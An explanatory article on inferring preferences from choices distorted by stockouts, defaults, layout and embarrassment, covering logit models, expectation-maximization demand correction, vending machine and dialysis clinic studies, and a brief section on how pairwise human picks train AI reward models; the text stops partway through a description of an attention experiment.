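# Telling what people prefer from what was available: learning from choices shaped by stockouts, defaults, layout and embarrassment

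## What a choice does and does not show about a preference

Revealed preference is the practice of working out what people want from what they do. Economists have long used it to study shoppers and commuters, whose purchases and journeys are recorded more often than their wishes. Online shops, recommender systems and AI assistants now rely on the same inference when they treat a purchase, a click or an accepted answer as a sign that someone liked that option better than the others. A preference, in this sense, is how a person ranks the options, and people don't always choose the one they rank highest. Their favourite may be out of stock or on page four of the listing, a form may have another option ticked by default, or they may be embarrassed to ask for what they want in front of a colleague.

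### One record, two explanations

Suppose 30 of every 100 visits to a vending machine end in a purchase of a particular snack, and everything else in the machine is always in stock. The snack may always be in stock too, and 30 percent of visitors like it best. Or it may be in stock only half the time, and 60 percent of visitors like it best but only half of them find it available. Sales are the same in both cases, so an operator deciding how many slots to give the snack can't tell from the sales total which is true.

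More sales data of the same kind would not help, because a million visits would produce about 300,000 sales in both cases. Economists call this a failure of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) describes the test as imagining unlimited data of the type one has, adding the model's assumptions, and asking whether together they determine a single answer. Here they don't. If *a* is the share of visits with the snack in stock and *p* is the share of visitors who like it best, the sales total determines only their product, *a* × *p* = 0.3. So *p* could be anything from 30 percent (if *a* = 1) to 100 percent (if *a* = 0.3). Because the data still rule out every value below 30 percent, this is usually called partial identification.

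A stock log would separate the two explanations by showing whether the 30 sales came from 100 stocked visits or 50. But going from "30 in 50" to "60 percent of visitors like it best" still assumes that the people who came while the snack was there have the same tastes as the people who came while it wasn't. If the operator refills the machine on Mondays and the snack's fans have noticed, 60 percent is too high. Lewbel remarks that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment. Here, the model is the claim that stock and taste are unrelated.

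That claim can fail badly. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, describes a hypothetical food-delivery platform whose customers divide equally between those who prefer Aki, a sushi place, and those who prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. A third restaurant, Chiyo, sells expensive sushi that nobody orders. The platform's algorithm shows Chiyo to 90 percent of the sushi lovers and 10 percent of the pizza lovers. An analyst with a complete log of which restaurants each customer saw then finds that Aki gets 10 percent of orders when Chiyo is absent and 90 percent when it is present. The analyst could conclude that seeing Chiyo makes people choose Aki, but the shares differ only because the algorithm showed Chiyo mostly to people who already preferred Aki.

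In this example, the analyst can correct the distortion by also counting how often each menu appeared. Everyone who ordered from Aki, on either menu, prefers it to Bella Napoli, and everyone who ordered from Bella Napoli prefers it to Aki. The two menus are equally common, so pooling the orders gives the right answer, 50 percent. For the three-restaurant menu, the answer is a range, 45 to 50 percent, because the few customers who ordered from Aki without seeing Chiyo might have preferred Chiyo. But Wang also proves that, in general, if nothing restricts how menus depend on tastes, perfectly consistent people could have produced any pattern of choices.

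### Available, noticed, declined

How much a choice reveals about a person's preferences depends on the choice set, which is the options they could actually have taken when they chose. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) describe the two extremes in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*. If everything on the full list was available, the choice reveals that the person prefers what they took to all the rest, but if only one option was available, taking it reveals nothing about their preferences.

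An observer who knows only the minimum number of options each person had can still work out how low the chosen option could rank for that person. Suppose there are five options and each person had at least two of them. The chosen option must then be among that person's top four, because they would have preferred any other available option to their least favourite. If each person had at least four of the five, the chosen option must be among their top two. In general, with *n* options and at least *k* available, the choice is among the person's best *n* − *k* + 1.

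Barseghyan and colleagues apply this reasoning to car insurance, where households pick a deductible (the part of a claim they pay themselves). The model could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if they had picked from less than the full list. Once the model allows for that, low risk aversion is enough to account for the data, and at least a quarter of households appear effectively indifferent to risk. Some earlier studies had reported risk aversion that seemed implausibly strong, and part of it may have been the effect of households choosing from fewer options.

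A person may also consider only some of the options available. The consideration set is the part of the choice set that the person noticed and weighed. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) uses a single phrase for hidden choice sets and limited consideration, which makes sense for an econometrician because both put the same unknown into the equations. They are rather different problems for anyone collecting data, because a shop can log what was on the shelf but will find it much harder to log what a customer overlooked.

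Suppose someone likes option Z best, then Y, then X, and sees them listed in the order X, Y, Z. They take X if they read one entry, Y if they read two, and Z if they read all three. The options and the person's ranking are the same in all three cases. *(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) includes an example of this form. In the title, *A* is the set of alternatives and *f* is the frame, a feature of the presentation that affects choice but not preference, such as the order of names on a ballot or the option that an online shop has preselected.

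People can also choose none of the options on offer, which is called the outside option. It is easy to forget because it often goes unrecorded. If 40 of the 100 visitors to the vending machine looked and walked away, the snack's 30 sales are half of all sales but only 30 percent of visits. A sales log alone gives only the first figure.

### The logit choice model

Most of the methods for undoing these distortions need some rule linking preferences to choices, and the commonest is the logit choice model. Each option *j* has a positive weight *w*, and a person facing the set *S* of available options picks *j* with probability

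$$P(j \mid S) = \frac{w_j}{\sum_{k \in S} w_k}$$

It is usual to write the weight as $w_j = e^{u_j}$, where $u_j$ is the option's average utility, a number for how much people like it. The formula then follows from a simple story, which Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, sets out: each person's utility for an option is the average plus a random individual part, people take whatever has the highest total, and the random parts are independent draws from one particular distribution (the type I extreme value distribution). With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

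$$P(A \mid \{A,B\}) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

so that all that matters is the difference between the two utilities.

If cola has a weight of 5, lemonade 3 and water 2, their shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent when all three are in the machine. When the cola runs out, lemonade's share doubles to 3/5, or 60 percent, and water's rises to 2/5, or 40 percent, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

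The odds between lemonade and water were 3 to 2 both before and after the cola ran out. They stayed the same because the model assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This central assumption, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, lets an analyst estimate weights from one menu and predict choices from another that nobody has yet faced.

The logit model's assumption that removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged is also sometimes plainly wrong. In the standard example, given by Rodríguez, half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus, and bus passengers don't care about the colour. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers presumably all move to the red bus, so the train and the bus each carry half the commuters. The logit model keeps the odds of train to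 red bus at 2 to 1, so it predicts that only a third of the blue bus's passengers switch to the red bus and the rest take the train. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, credits the economist Gérard Debreu with the objection that the model gives too large a combined share to two options that people see as near-duplicates. A stockout correction that uses the plain logit has the same weakness. When diet cola runs out, it will predict that too many of its buyers switch to water.

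Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, used simulations with known preferences to measure how much error comes from getting the choice set wrong in such a model. They simulated a thousand consumers who all responded equally strongly to a product attribute and each made ten choices among up to five products. They removed one randomly selected product from some consumers' choice sets, then estimated a logit as if everyone had had all five. The estimated response to the attribute was off by 11 percent when 10 percent of consumers were missing a product, by 26 percent when 30 percent were, and by 36 percent when half were. With the true choice sets, the error stayed below half a percent.

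The estimates were too low because consumers appeared to reject attractive products that they had never been able to buy, which made attractiveness seem to matter less. A more flexible logit, which lets tastes vary from person to person, reduced the error in the average. But because of the missing options, it also estimated substantial differences in taste among consumers who had been given identical tastes.

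In a plain logit, an analyst can leave out some options that people had, study only the choices among the rest, and still get consistent estimates because of the independence assumption. Adding options that people did not have biases the estimates, so when in doubt, it is safer to assume a shorter menu.

### Where the distortions act

A stockout removes an option from the choice set, so people can't choose it however much they want it. An observer with a stock log can at least know that this happened.

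Layout affects the consideration set without changing the choice set. The hotel on page four is available to everyone, but most people don't scroll that far. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) uses records from an online wine retailer and counts a customer as preferring one kind of wine to another if the customer bought the first and never the second. But the customer may never have seen the second. Popular wines enter many such comparisons and obscure ones very few, so a naive estimate confuses taste with exposure, meaning whether the customer saw the wine on screen. To address this, the paper gives more weight to comparisons that were less likely to occur, a technique called inverse propensity weighting.

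A person who ends up with a default, the option they get by doing nothing, may not have chosen it. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers must opt in, 40 percent give permission. If they must opt out, 65 percent do. Customers are free to decide under both policies, but most refuse under the first and most agree under the second. In one model they discuss, active people weigh both options while passive people consider only the default. The passive people resemble travellers who overlook a hotel because of a bad layout, except that those travellers still pick some other hotel, while a customer who ignores the form is recorded as having made a decision. Goldin and Reck try to get around this problem by using the consistent choosers, people who would end up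 with the same option under either default. They also assume that everyone has a definite underlying ranking, which is open to dispute for a person who takes whichever option is the default.

Choices made in front of other people are harder to interpret. Suppose a man at a pharmacy counter wants haemorrhoid cream, sees a neighbour in the queue and buys toothpaste instead. He knew the cream was in stock, considered it and actively chose something else to avoid embarrassment. It is hard to call embarrassment a constraint in the way an empty shelf is one, because avoiding it may be among the things he wants.

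Goldin and Reck count a feature of the situation as a frame only if it leaves the person's preferences over the options unchanged. The season is not a frame for someone who takes hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, because it affects which is better to have. Likewise, "the cream, with a neighbour watching" and "the cream, alone" might be two different options, and the man might sincerely rank toothpaste above the first and below the second. His purchase would then reveal a preference, but one that won't carry over to an online pharmacy. Goldin and Reck also allow that the mental burden of *selecting* an option can count as a frame, so long as it doesn't change how much the person wants to end up with it. Embarrassment could work that way. If the man dreads thirty seconds at the counter but would be glad to have the cream at home, the neighbour's presence looks much more like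 a frame. If he would be ashamed to own the cream, the shame is part of his preference. The receipt for the toothpaste and any log of what was on the shelf would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which one is true.

### From choices to a reward model

Developers of AI systems use the two-option logit in almost the form given above. They collect many picks in which a person reads two draft answers to the same request and chooses one. They use these picks to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model so that the two-option formula, with scores in place of utilities, gives a high probability to the picks people made. Chen and colleagues fit their wine comparisons on the same principle. If people pick draft A over draft B three times in four, draft A's score should end up about 1.1 higher than draft B's, since 1.1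 is roughly the natural logarithm of 3. The developers then train the AI system itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The formula uses only the difference between scores, and a person who has no way to reject both drafts will pick a winner even when both are bad. Like other choices, the picks also depend on the circumstances in which people made them. The person had only two drafts to choose from and may have skimmed one of them, and anything that swayed the pick can end up in the score.

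## Vending machines: estimating demand when products run out

When a vending machine runs out of cola, cola sales stop although people still want it, and lemonade sales rise although nobody likes lemonade more than before. Researchers call the demand lost by the sold-out product "spilled demand" and the part of it that shifts to other products "recaptured demand". An operator who judges popularity by total sales will therefore underestimate demand for products that sell out and overestimate it for those that stay in stock.

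Customers often buy a substitute when their first choice is unavailable, which is called recapture. Earlier studies cited in *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data* (Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff, 2012) put the share who do so at about 45 percent in shops and between 15 and 55 percent for airlines. *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution* (Anupindi, Dada and Gupta, 1998) studied six brands of drink in vending machines in a midwestern American city. It found that raw sales rates were misleading even for brands with very few stockouts, presumably because those brands were picking up other brands' customers.

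### Counting the same customer twice

Airlines use a rule of thumb to estimate spilled demand. If a fare class was open for 10 days of a 30-day month and took 20 bookings, they multiply 20 by 30/10 and estimate demand at 60. Vulcano and colleagues point out that some of the 20 bookings may have come from customers who wanted a different fare that was closed, and the rule triples those bookings too.

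Even when all 20 bookings are genuine, the rule can still overcount customers. Suppose two people a day want fare A and one person a day wants fare B. B is open all month and A for only 10 days, and when A is closed, half of the people who wanted it book B. A takes 20 bookings, which the rule correctly scales up to 60. B takes 10 bookings while both fares are open and 40 over the other 20 days. B's total of 50 isn't adjusted, because B never closed. The two totals add up to 110 customers, but there were only 90. The extra 20 are people who wanted A and booked B, and they are counted twice, in A's total through the scaling and in B's through their bookings.

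### The expectation-maximization correction

To avoid this, an analyst has to estimate how many buyers of each product would have preferred something that was missing. Vulcano and colleagues do this by estimating primary demand, the number of people who would choose each product first if everything were available. Their method needs the sales of each product in each period, a list of what was in stock, and the seller's market share.

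They assume that people choose by the logit model, in which each product *j* has a weight $w_j$ and the outside option of buying nothing or buying elsewhere has a weight of 1. Let *W* be the total weight of all the products and $W_t$ the total weight of those in stock in period *t*. A visitor buys product *j* with probability $w_j/(W_t+1)$ if it is in stock, and would buy it with probability $w_j/(W+1)$ if every product were in stock.

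The analyst could work out primary demand from the sales and the weights, or the weights from primary demand, but knows neither the weights nor primary demand. The expectation-maximization algorithm, a general method for incomplete data, starts with a guess at the weights and uses it to fill in the missing demand. It then re-estimates the weights from the completed data and repeats the process with the new weights.

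1. Start by treating each product's total sales as its primary demand $N_j$. If the seller's market share is *s*, set the number of people who prefer the outside option to $N_0 = \frac{1-s}{s}\sum_j N_j$, and set each weight to $w_j = N_j/N_0$.

2. For each product in stock in period *t*, take its sales $z_{jt}$ and keep only the part that came from people who wanted it first:
$$X_{jt} = z_{jt}\,\frac{W_t+1}{W+1}$$
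The fraction is the chance that *j* is a visitor's first choice, $w_j/(W+1)$, divided by the chance that the visitor buys it, $w_j/(W_t+1)$. The remaining sales are recaptured demand.

3. For each sold-out product, first estimate how many people came. If $m_t$ is the number of purchases of any kind in the period, and a share $W_t/(W_t+1)$ of visitors bought something, there were about $m_t(W_t+1)/W_t$ visitors. The product's primary demand is its share of them:
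$$X_{jt} = \frac{w_j}{W+1}\cdot\frac{W_t+1}{W_t}\,m_t$$

4. Estimate how many people would have taken the outside option even with everything in stock, $X_{0t} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_j X_{jt}$.

5. Add up the periods to get new totals $N_j$ and $N_0$, set $w_j = N_j/N_0$ again, and go back to step 2. Stop when the estimates hardly change.

The fit to the observed sales never gets worse from one round to the next. The algorithm can still stop at a local optimum instead of the best overall solution, so it is worth trying several starting points.

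### Five products and fifteen periods

Vulcano and colleagues tested the method on simulated sales with known preferences. About 50 visitors arrived in each of 15 periods and chose among five products with weights of 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The products became unavailable one by one, starting with the most popular. The researchers gave the algorithm the correct market share, 70 percent. In the table, the scaling rule is the airline rule, and the last column shows the average demand implied by the true weights.

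| Product | Periods in stock | Units sold | Scaling rule | Algorithm | True demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 187.5 | 207.5 | 223.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 180.0 | 166.3 | 156.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 106.7 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 | 80.0 | 48.3 | 44.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 26 | 26.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 |

The best-liked product came fourth in sales, behind a product with a fifth of its weight. The algorithm's estimates are all within 10 percent of the truth. The scaling rule also ranks the products correctly, but it gives product 4 almost twice its true demand and product 5 more than twice, because some of their sales were to people who wanted something else. The algorithm estimates that 515 people would have bought something from a full machine, of whom about 206 got their first choice, 70 took a substitute and 239 left with nothing.

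In the final period, only product 5 was left, and it sold three units. Its estimated weight of 0.052 means that it attracts about one visitor in twenty, so the algorithm estimates that 61 people came and that 17 of them wanted product 1. The estimate was close, since 55 people actually came, but with the same weights a fourth sale would have raised it by 20. When only an unpopular product is in stock, small chance differences in its sales have a large effect on the estimated demand for everything else.

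### The people who bought nothing

The algorithm needs the market share because sales alone don't show how many people left without buying. Suppose two equally popular snacks sell 30 units each on Monday. On Tuesday one of them is missing and the other sells 40. Perhaps 90 people came on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, and each snack is as attractive as buying nothing, with a weight of 1. Or perhaps 75 came on Monday and 60 on Tuesday, and each snack has a weight of 2. Both accounts match the sales on both days.

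This works for any set of products. Multiply all the weights by the same number, adjust the visitors in each period to compensate, and the predicted sales stay the same. A count of visitors would settle it. So would knowing that equally many people came on both days, since the only remaining answer would then be 120 visitors a day and a weight of 0.5. Without such information the analyst has to bring in a market share from elsewhere. (People who rate chatbot drafts often have no outside option at all.)

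A wrong market share doesn't change the odds between products, but it distorts how attractive they all seem compared with buying nothing. If the true share is 81 percent and the analyst enters 97, the weights come out about eight times too large. Vulcano and colleagues tested shares that were 10 and 20 percent too high or too low, in simulations where each product was in stock 70 percent of the time. The weights were often far off, but the estimates of primary demand changed relatively little.

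They also state that expected primary demand for the seller's own products does not depend on the scale of the weights. Their formulas support this only when everything is in stock. In the snack example, Tuesday's primary demand for the missing snack is about 27 if the weights are 1 and 24 if they are 2. In the five-product example, where stockouts are severe, entering a market share of 56 percent instead of 70 raises the estimate for product 1 from 207.5 to about 253. The market share therefore matters most when stockouts are severe, which is also when the correction is most needed.

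The analyst must also decide which products customers compare. Vulcano and colleagues applied the algorithm to bookings on a route where an airline ran two flights a day. When they assumed that customers chose among the fares on both flights, they estimated that the airline had lost 42 percent of the sales it would have made with every fare open. When they assumed that each customer considered only one of the flights, they estimated losses of 33 percent for one flight and 86 percent for the other. Under both assumptions, the predictions passed a standard test of fit to the bookings.

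### When the moment of the stockout is unknown

So far, each product has been either in stock or out of stock for a whole period. In practice, a product can run out between stock readings. If a machine had two colas at noon and none at four o'clock, the operator doesn't know which of the customers who bought lemonade in between could have bought a cola instead.

Anupindi and colleagues treated the time of each stockout as the missing data and also used expectation-maximization. Their general model gives every combination of available products its own set of purchase rates. Six brands can form 63 combinations, far too many to estimate from the records they had, so they restricted how customers could substitute. According to *Structural Estimation of the Effect of Out-of-Stocks* (Musalem, Olivares and colleagues, 2010), Anupindi and colleagues assumed that a customer whose first choice is missing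 may try one other brand but leaves if that is gone too.

Conlon and Mortimer (2008), in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, link the combinations through a single model of preferences. When a stockout is unseen, they use the number of units left at the start of the window and their current estimates to calculate the probability that five, ten or twenty other customers came before the last cola sold. They use those probabilities to divide the lemonade sales into expected numbers before and after the stockout, then re-estimate preferences and repeat. The calculation becomes computationally demanding when several products run out in the same window.

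Musalem and colleagues avoid that difficulty by simulating the order in which people bought. In their illustration, six customers visit a shop that has one unit of B and plenty of C. One buys B, two buy C and three buy nothing. All six had a choice of both products if the customer who bought B came last, but the other five found B sold out if that customer came first. The procedure starts from one possible order, repeatedly considers swapping two customers, and makes the swap more often when the new order fits the estimated preferences better. Over many rounds, each order comes up in proportion to its probability. The procedure works however many products run out, but it needs the number of customers who came, which a shop can approximate from its total count of transactions.

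### Fifty-four machines on a campus

Conlon and Mortimer applied their method to 54 snack machines at Arizona State University, using data from the spring semesters of 2003 and 2004. The machines reported sales and stock wirelessly about every four hours. Prices didn't change, and there were no promotions. Most products were out of stock 2 or 3 percent of the time, but chocolate doughnuts were out about a fifth of the time. Around 17 percent of the data came from periods in which something ran out. Conlon and Mortimer set the outside option by assumption, starting from 360 potential customers per machine per day and adjusting for busy and quiet machines, nights and weekends.

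They estimated preferences in three ways. The first followed the usual practice of treating every product a machine normally carried as always available. The second accounted for products known to be missing, but dropped the windows in which a product ran out at an unknown moment. The third kept those windows and used expectation-maximization to divide their sales.

One of their models was a nested logit, which groups similar products and lets products in the same group compete more closely than the plain logit allows. It can therefore predict that most buyers of a missing chocolate bar will switch to other chocolate bars. A nesting parameter of 1 gives the plain logit, and a value near 0 means that products in the group are almost interchangeable. A value above 1 is hard to reconcile with people choosing what they like best. The table gives the nested-logit results. Its last two rows come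 from a simulated week in which a busy machine lacks the two best sellers in each of five categories.

| | Everything assumed in stock | Unclear windows dropped | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting parameter, one for all categories | 0.53 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Nesting parameter for crisps and similar snacks | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Predicted weekly sales of a full machine | 245 | 229 | 252 |
| Displaced buyers who take a substitute | 35% | 10% | 36% |
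| Weekly profit lost | $33.01 | $45.48 | $35.62 |

Assuming that everything was in stock made products within a category look more interchangeable than the corrected estimates suggest. The corrected model also predicted a 7.9 percent larger profit loss. In a second model, which let people differ in their taste for fat, salt and sugar, the correction raised the predicted loss from $36.19 to $40.40, or 11.6 percent. The estimates for individual categories differed much more than these totals. For crisps and similar snacks, the nested logit's predicted loss was $2.41 under the full-stock assumption and $10.32 after the correction.

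Dropping the unclear windows gave the strangest results. With a nesting parameter of 1.47, the model predicts that when the most popular crisps run out, people also buy *fewer* of the other crisps. Dropping the windows biases the estimates because products tend to run out when demand is high. If a machine starts each day with three doughnuts, it sells out whenever three or more people want one, and an analyst who discards those days will never see more than two sales, however popular doughnuts are. Musalem and colleagues give the same warning and add that dropping these periods throws away useful information about what people buy instead.

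Nobody knows the true preferences of the people who walked past these machines, so the study can show how far the three treatments disagree but not how close the corrected one came to the truth. The figures of 8 to 12 percent come from the 2010 revision of the working paper, and the estimates changed before the article appeared in a journal in 2013. In the 2010 revision, correcting for stockouts raised predicted doughnut sales from 8.50 to 10.47 a week in the model with varying tastes, an increase of 23 percent. Conlon and Mortimer's *Online Appendix for "Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability"*, which accompanies the published article, gives 4.62 and 7.20, an increase of 56 percent. The correction works in the same direction in both versions, but its size for a given product depends on the details of the estimation.

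### Are stockouts random?

All these methods assume that what is in stock is unrelated to what customers prefer. Conlon and Mortimer argue that this is reasonable for vending machines. The operator decides how many bags of pretzels to load, and so how likely they are to run out, but who takes the last bag depends on who happens to walk past.

The argument is weaker if tastes change during the day. Conlon and Mortimer note that morning and afternoon customers may differ. If pretzels usually run out around noon and afternoon customers like chocolate more, the model will wrongly count the extra chocolate sales as pretzel buyers switching. Wang's food-delivery platform had the same problem in a more extreme form.

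Managers can also link stock to taste by ordering more of what they expect customers to want. Musalem and colleagues describe a shop manager who does this using local knowledge, while an analyst at head office sees only that stock and sales rose together. They suggest modelling the stock level as well, using influences unrelated to taste, such as storage costs and distance to the warehouse. When they did this with their shampoo data, the estimates hardly changed. This suggests the problem was small for shampoo, where they had already accounted for seasons and promotions, but it is little evidence about a vending machine next to a sports hall.

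A more direct approach is to take products away on purpose. In several field experiments, Conlon and Mortimer (2010), *Effects of Product Availability*, removed top-selling products from vending machines and studied what people bought instead. Because the researchers chose when a product disappeared, a surge in demand couldn't be the reason it was missing.

### Stock records and empty shelves

Stock records are often wrong. Vulcano and colleagues cite a study by DeHoratius and Raman, who found errors in 65 percent of 370,000 inventory records at a large American retailer. The errors averaged around 35 percent of the stock on the shelf. They do harm when the computer lists a product as in stock but the shelf is empty, because the algorithm then treats the zero sales as evidence that nobody wanted the product and lowers its weight. Crawford and colleagues' simulations contained the same mistake.

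Even an accurate stock total may not show whether a product was on the shelf, because many systems count the shelf and the back room together. Musalem and colleagues note that their method requires only a record of whether a product was available at the start and end of each period, which staff can check by walking past the shelves. Availability is easier to track in a vending machine, because there is no back room and customers can't carry products around before paying. Other settings may have no record of availability at all, as when a dialysis clinic turns a patient away and nobody writes it down.

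### Sold out but still on display

The logit model treats a sold-out product as if it had never existed. But people can often see it, as a greyed-out item on a web page or a crossed-out dish on a menu, and seeing it may change what they choose. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments on such options, which psychologists call phantoms. In some, an unavailable option made people more likely to choose a similar but inferior one. In others, the unavailable option was the inferior one, and people became more likely to choose the better option it resembled. In one experiment, unavailable options made decisions slower and worse, and participants would pay to avoid seeing them.

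Li and colleagues explain the shifts in choice through attention. In their model, a person notices each visible option with some fixed probability, and noticing one option can bring another to mind. The person then chooses the best available option they have considered. Suppose a shopper prefers shoe X to shoe Y but notices X only half the time, so she buys it half the time. The shop now displays a sold-out luxury version of X, which she notices 40 percent of the time and which always reminds her of X. She overlooks X only if she notices neither version, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so she buys X 70 percent of the time. Her ranking of X and Y hasn't changed, but a logit model fitted to her purchases would give X a higher weight.

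Li and colleagues prove that an analyst can still recover the shopper's full ranking if every sold-out option always stays visible and the analyst observes enough different combinations of availability. The analyst compares how often the shopper buys Y when it is the only thing available with how often she buys it when X is available too. Making X available reduces purchases of Y only if she prefers X. The proof covers a person with one fixed ranking who notices options independently of one another, and it doesn't always let the analyst tell which of two associated options the person noticed first. The result depends on visibility, so a shop that greys out some sold-out items and hides others would have to log which it did, because its stock file would be the same either way.

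## Dialysis clinics: estimating preferences when refusals go unrecorded

In the United States, people whose kidneys fail usually visit a clinic two or three times a week and spend three or four hours connected to a machine that cleans their blood. Clinics have a limited number of machines and staff, so they sometimes turn new patients away. Federal records show where each patient was treated but not which clinics refused them, so they lack the information about availability that a vending machine's stock log provides. A patient who travels eight miles to a clinic may like it best, or may have been turned away by three nearer ones.

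*Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2025) shows what is needed to separate the two explanations and applies the result to California. An analyst needs one variable that affects only which clinic patients want, and another that affects only which patients a clinic accepts. The paper uses distance from the patient's home to the clinic as the first variable. The second is how full the clinic is, compared with its normal level, when the patient starts dialysis.

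### Two clinics

Suppose a town has two clinics, North and South, and South accepts everyone. A patient starts at North if she prefers it and North accepts her, and otherwise starts at South. The table gives the number who start at North out of every 100 new patients.

| | North has plenty of room | North is crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who live next door to North | 100 | 50 |
| Patients who live halfway between the clinics | 60 | 30 |

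Assume for now that everyone next door wants North, and that North accepts everyone when it has plenty of room. We can then infer from the 50 that North accepts half of all patients when it is crowded, and from the 60 that 60 percent of the halfway patients prefer North. The 30 are halfway patients who want North and get in even when it is crowded. They are half of the 60, so North's refusals seem unrelated to what patients prefer. If there were only 20, North would be refusing mainly the people who wanted it.

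Now suppose North is always crowded, so the analyst has only the right-hand column. Of the 100 halfway patients, North still accepts 50, of whom 30 want it and 20 don't. The other 50 go to South whichever clinic they prefer, so anywhere from 30 to 80 percent of halfway patients could prefer North. If instead crowding varied but everyone lived halfway, the analyst would know that 60 percent prefer North, but not whether a crowded North would accept the 40 percent who prefer South. Agarwal and Somaini prove more generally that even unlimited variation in distance can't reveal preferences without either a variable that shifts admission or further assumptions.

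Real data seldom contain such extreme cases, so the proof uses differences. When North is crowded, it takes 50 fewer of the next-door patients and 30 fewer of the halfway patients. The difference of 20 is the number who would want North if they lived next door but not if they lived halfway, and whom North accepts only when it has room. Repeating the comparison for many small steps in distance and crowding shows how many patients have each combination of willingness to travel and acceptability to the clinic. But estimating the total share who prefer North still requires distance and crowding to vary widely.

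### If crowding also puts patients off

The argument fails if patients dislike crowded clinics. Suppose that when North is crowded, a third of the patients who would otherwise want to go there no longer do, and North refuses a quarter of the rest. Of the 60 halfway patients who like North when it has room, 40 still want it and 30 get in. Among the patients next door, about 67 still want it and 50 get in. The table is the same as before, but North has refused only 10 halfway patients who wanted to go there. An analyst who assumes that crowding doesn't change preferences would estimate that it had refused 30.

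Agarwal and Somaini call this the main threat to their interpretation. They respond that they use only short-term crowding, measured against each clinic's own trend. This crowding doesn't last, with a correlation of just 0.06 from one year to the next. Someone who expects to attend for years has little reason to care that a clinic is four patients above normal this week. This seems reasonable, but it depends on what patients notice and expect. Saruya and Takahashi (2025) found that care outcomes in Japanese nursing facilities get worse when the same facility is fuller. If dialysis patients or their doctors notice something similar and expect it to continue, crowding will affect patients' preferences.

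Similarly, distance must not affect whether a clinic accepts a patient. This assumption would fail if clinics turned down people who live far away, expecting them to miss sessions.

### California, 2015 to 2018

The study's main text describes 552 clinics and 41,913 new patients. Its tables list 553 clinics and 50,002 patients, of whom 43,423 started at one of those clinics. The average patient had six or seven clinics within five miles of home but travelled nearly seven miles.

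Agarwal and Somaini first checked whether crowding affects admissions. For each patient above a clinic's normal level, the time until its next new patient was about 1.6 percent longer. Patients who started dialysis when the clinics near them were unusually full also travelled further. The first result depends on how "normal" is defined. When the researchers used the plain number of patients and compared each clinic with itself over the whole period, fuller clinics took more new patients, presumably because growing clinics have both more patients and more arrivals. When they compared each clinic with itself within a single year, fuller clinics took fewer new patients.

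Estimating the full model is hard because a patient with fourteen clinics nearby could have faced any of 16,384 combinations of acceptances and refusals. The researchers avoid listing them all by alternating between two guesses. Given a guess about which clinics would accept a patient, her choice among them is evidence of her preferences. Given a guess about her preferences, every clinic she likes better than the one she attended must have refused her. The computer repeatedly updates each guess from the other, much as the vending machine methods fill in missing demand.

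A patient has an estimated 59.1 percent chance of being accepted by her first-choice clinic. Many clinics accept almost everyone, while others accept far fewer. If a model ignores refusals, the largest clinics look the most desirable, and some patients who were turned away from clinics they preferred appear to have unusual tastes. Adding a dislike of crowding to that model reduced the error only a little.

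Nobody has a list of refusals to check the 59.1 percent against. The estimate also relies on assumptions that the proof doesn't need. One is that, after accounting for recorded facts such as age, weight and insurance, one clinic's reasons for refusing a patient are unrelated to another's. But a patient with an unrecorded complication might well be refused everywhere. Agarwal and Somaini tried to allow for links between clinics' reasons, but the estimates were unstable.

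### Asymmetric responses to price

Customers can also miss options because they never look. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, detect this from asymmetric responses to price changes, without needing a variable that affects only attention or only taste.

Suppose customers already have insurance plan D and could switch to plan R. If they all compare both plans, a small rise in D's price should move as many people to R as an equal rise in R's price moves to D. Both changes affect people who are nearly indifferent between the plans, and about as many of them slightly prefer D as slightly prefer R.

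Now suppose only 20 percent of customers are paying attention, half of whom choose R, and the rest stay with D without looking. R's share is 10 percent. A $10 rise in R's price moves half a percentage point of all customers to D. A $10 rise in D's price moves half a point the other way, but it also prompts another 2 percent of customers to look around, and half of them pick R. R therefore gains 1.5 points, one point more than symmetry predicts. Dividing that extra point by R's 10 percent share gives 10 percent, which is exactly how much attention grew, from 20 to 22 percent of customers. In general, if *μ* is the share paying attention, *s* a plan's market share and *p* its price,

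$$\frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial p_D} = \frac{1}{s_R}\left[\frac{\partial s_R}{\partial p_D} - \frac{\partial s_D}{\partial p_R}\right]$$

This gives only the change in attention. To estimate the level of attention, the analyst must assume either that everyone would look if D became expensive enough, or that attention follows a particular curve as the price rises. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also cover the case where customers notice each product separately, with a probability that depends on that product's own price.

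They tested that version on 149 Yale students. Each student had $25 and made 50 choices among ten items from the university bookstore, one of which counted for real, giving 7,450 choices in all. A computer selected the items shown on each screen and was more likely to show expensive ones. The researchers then tried to infer the students' tastes without using the record of what was on screen.

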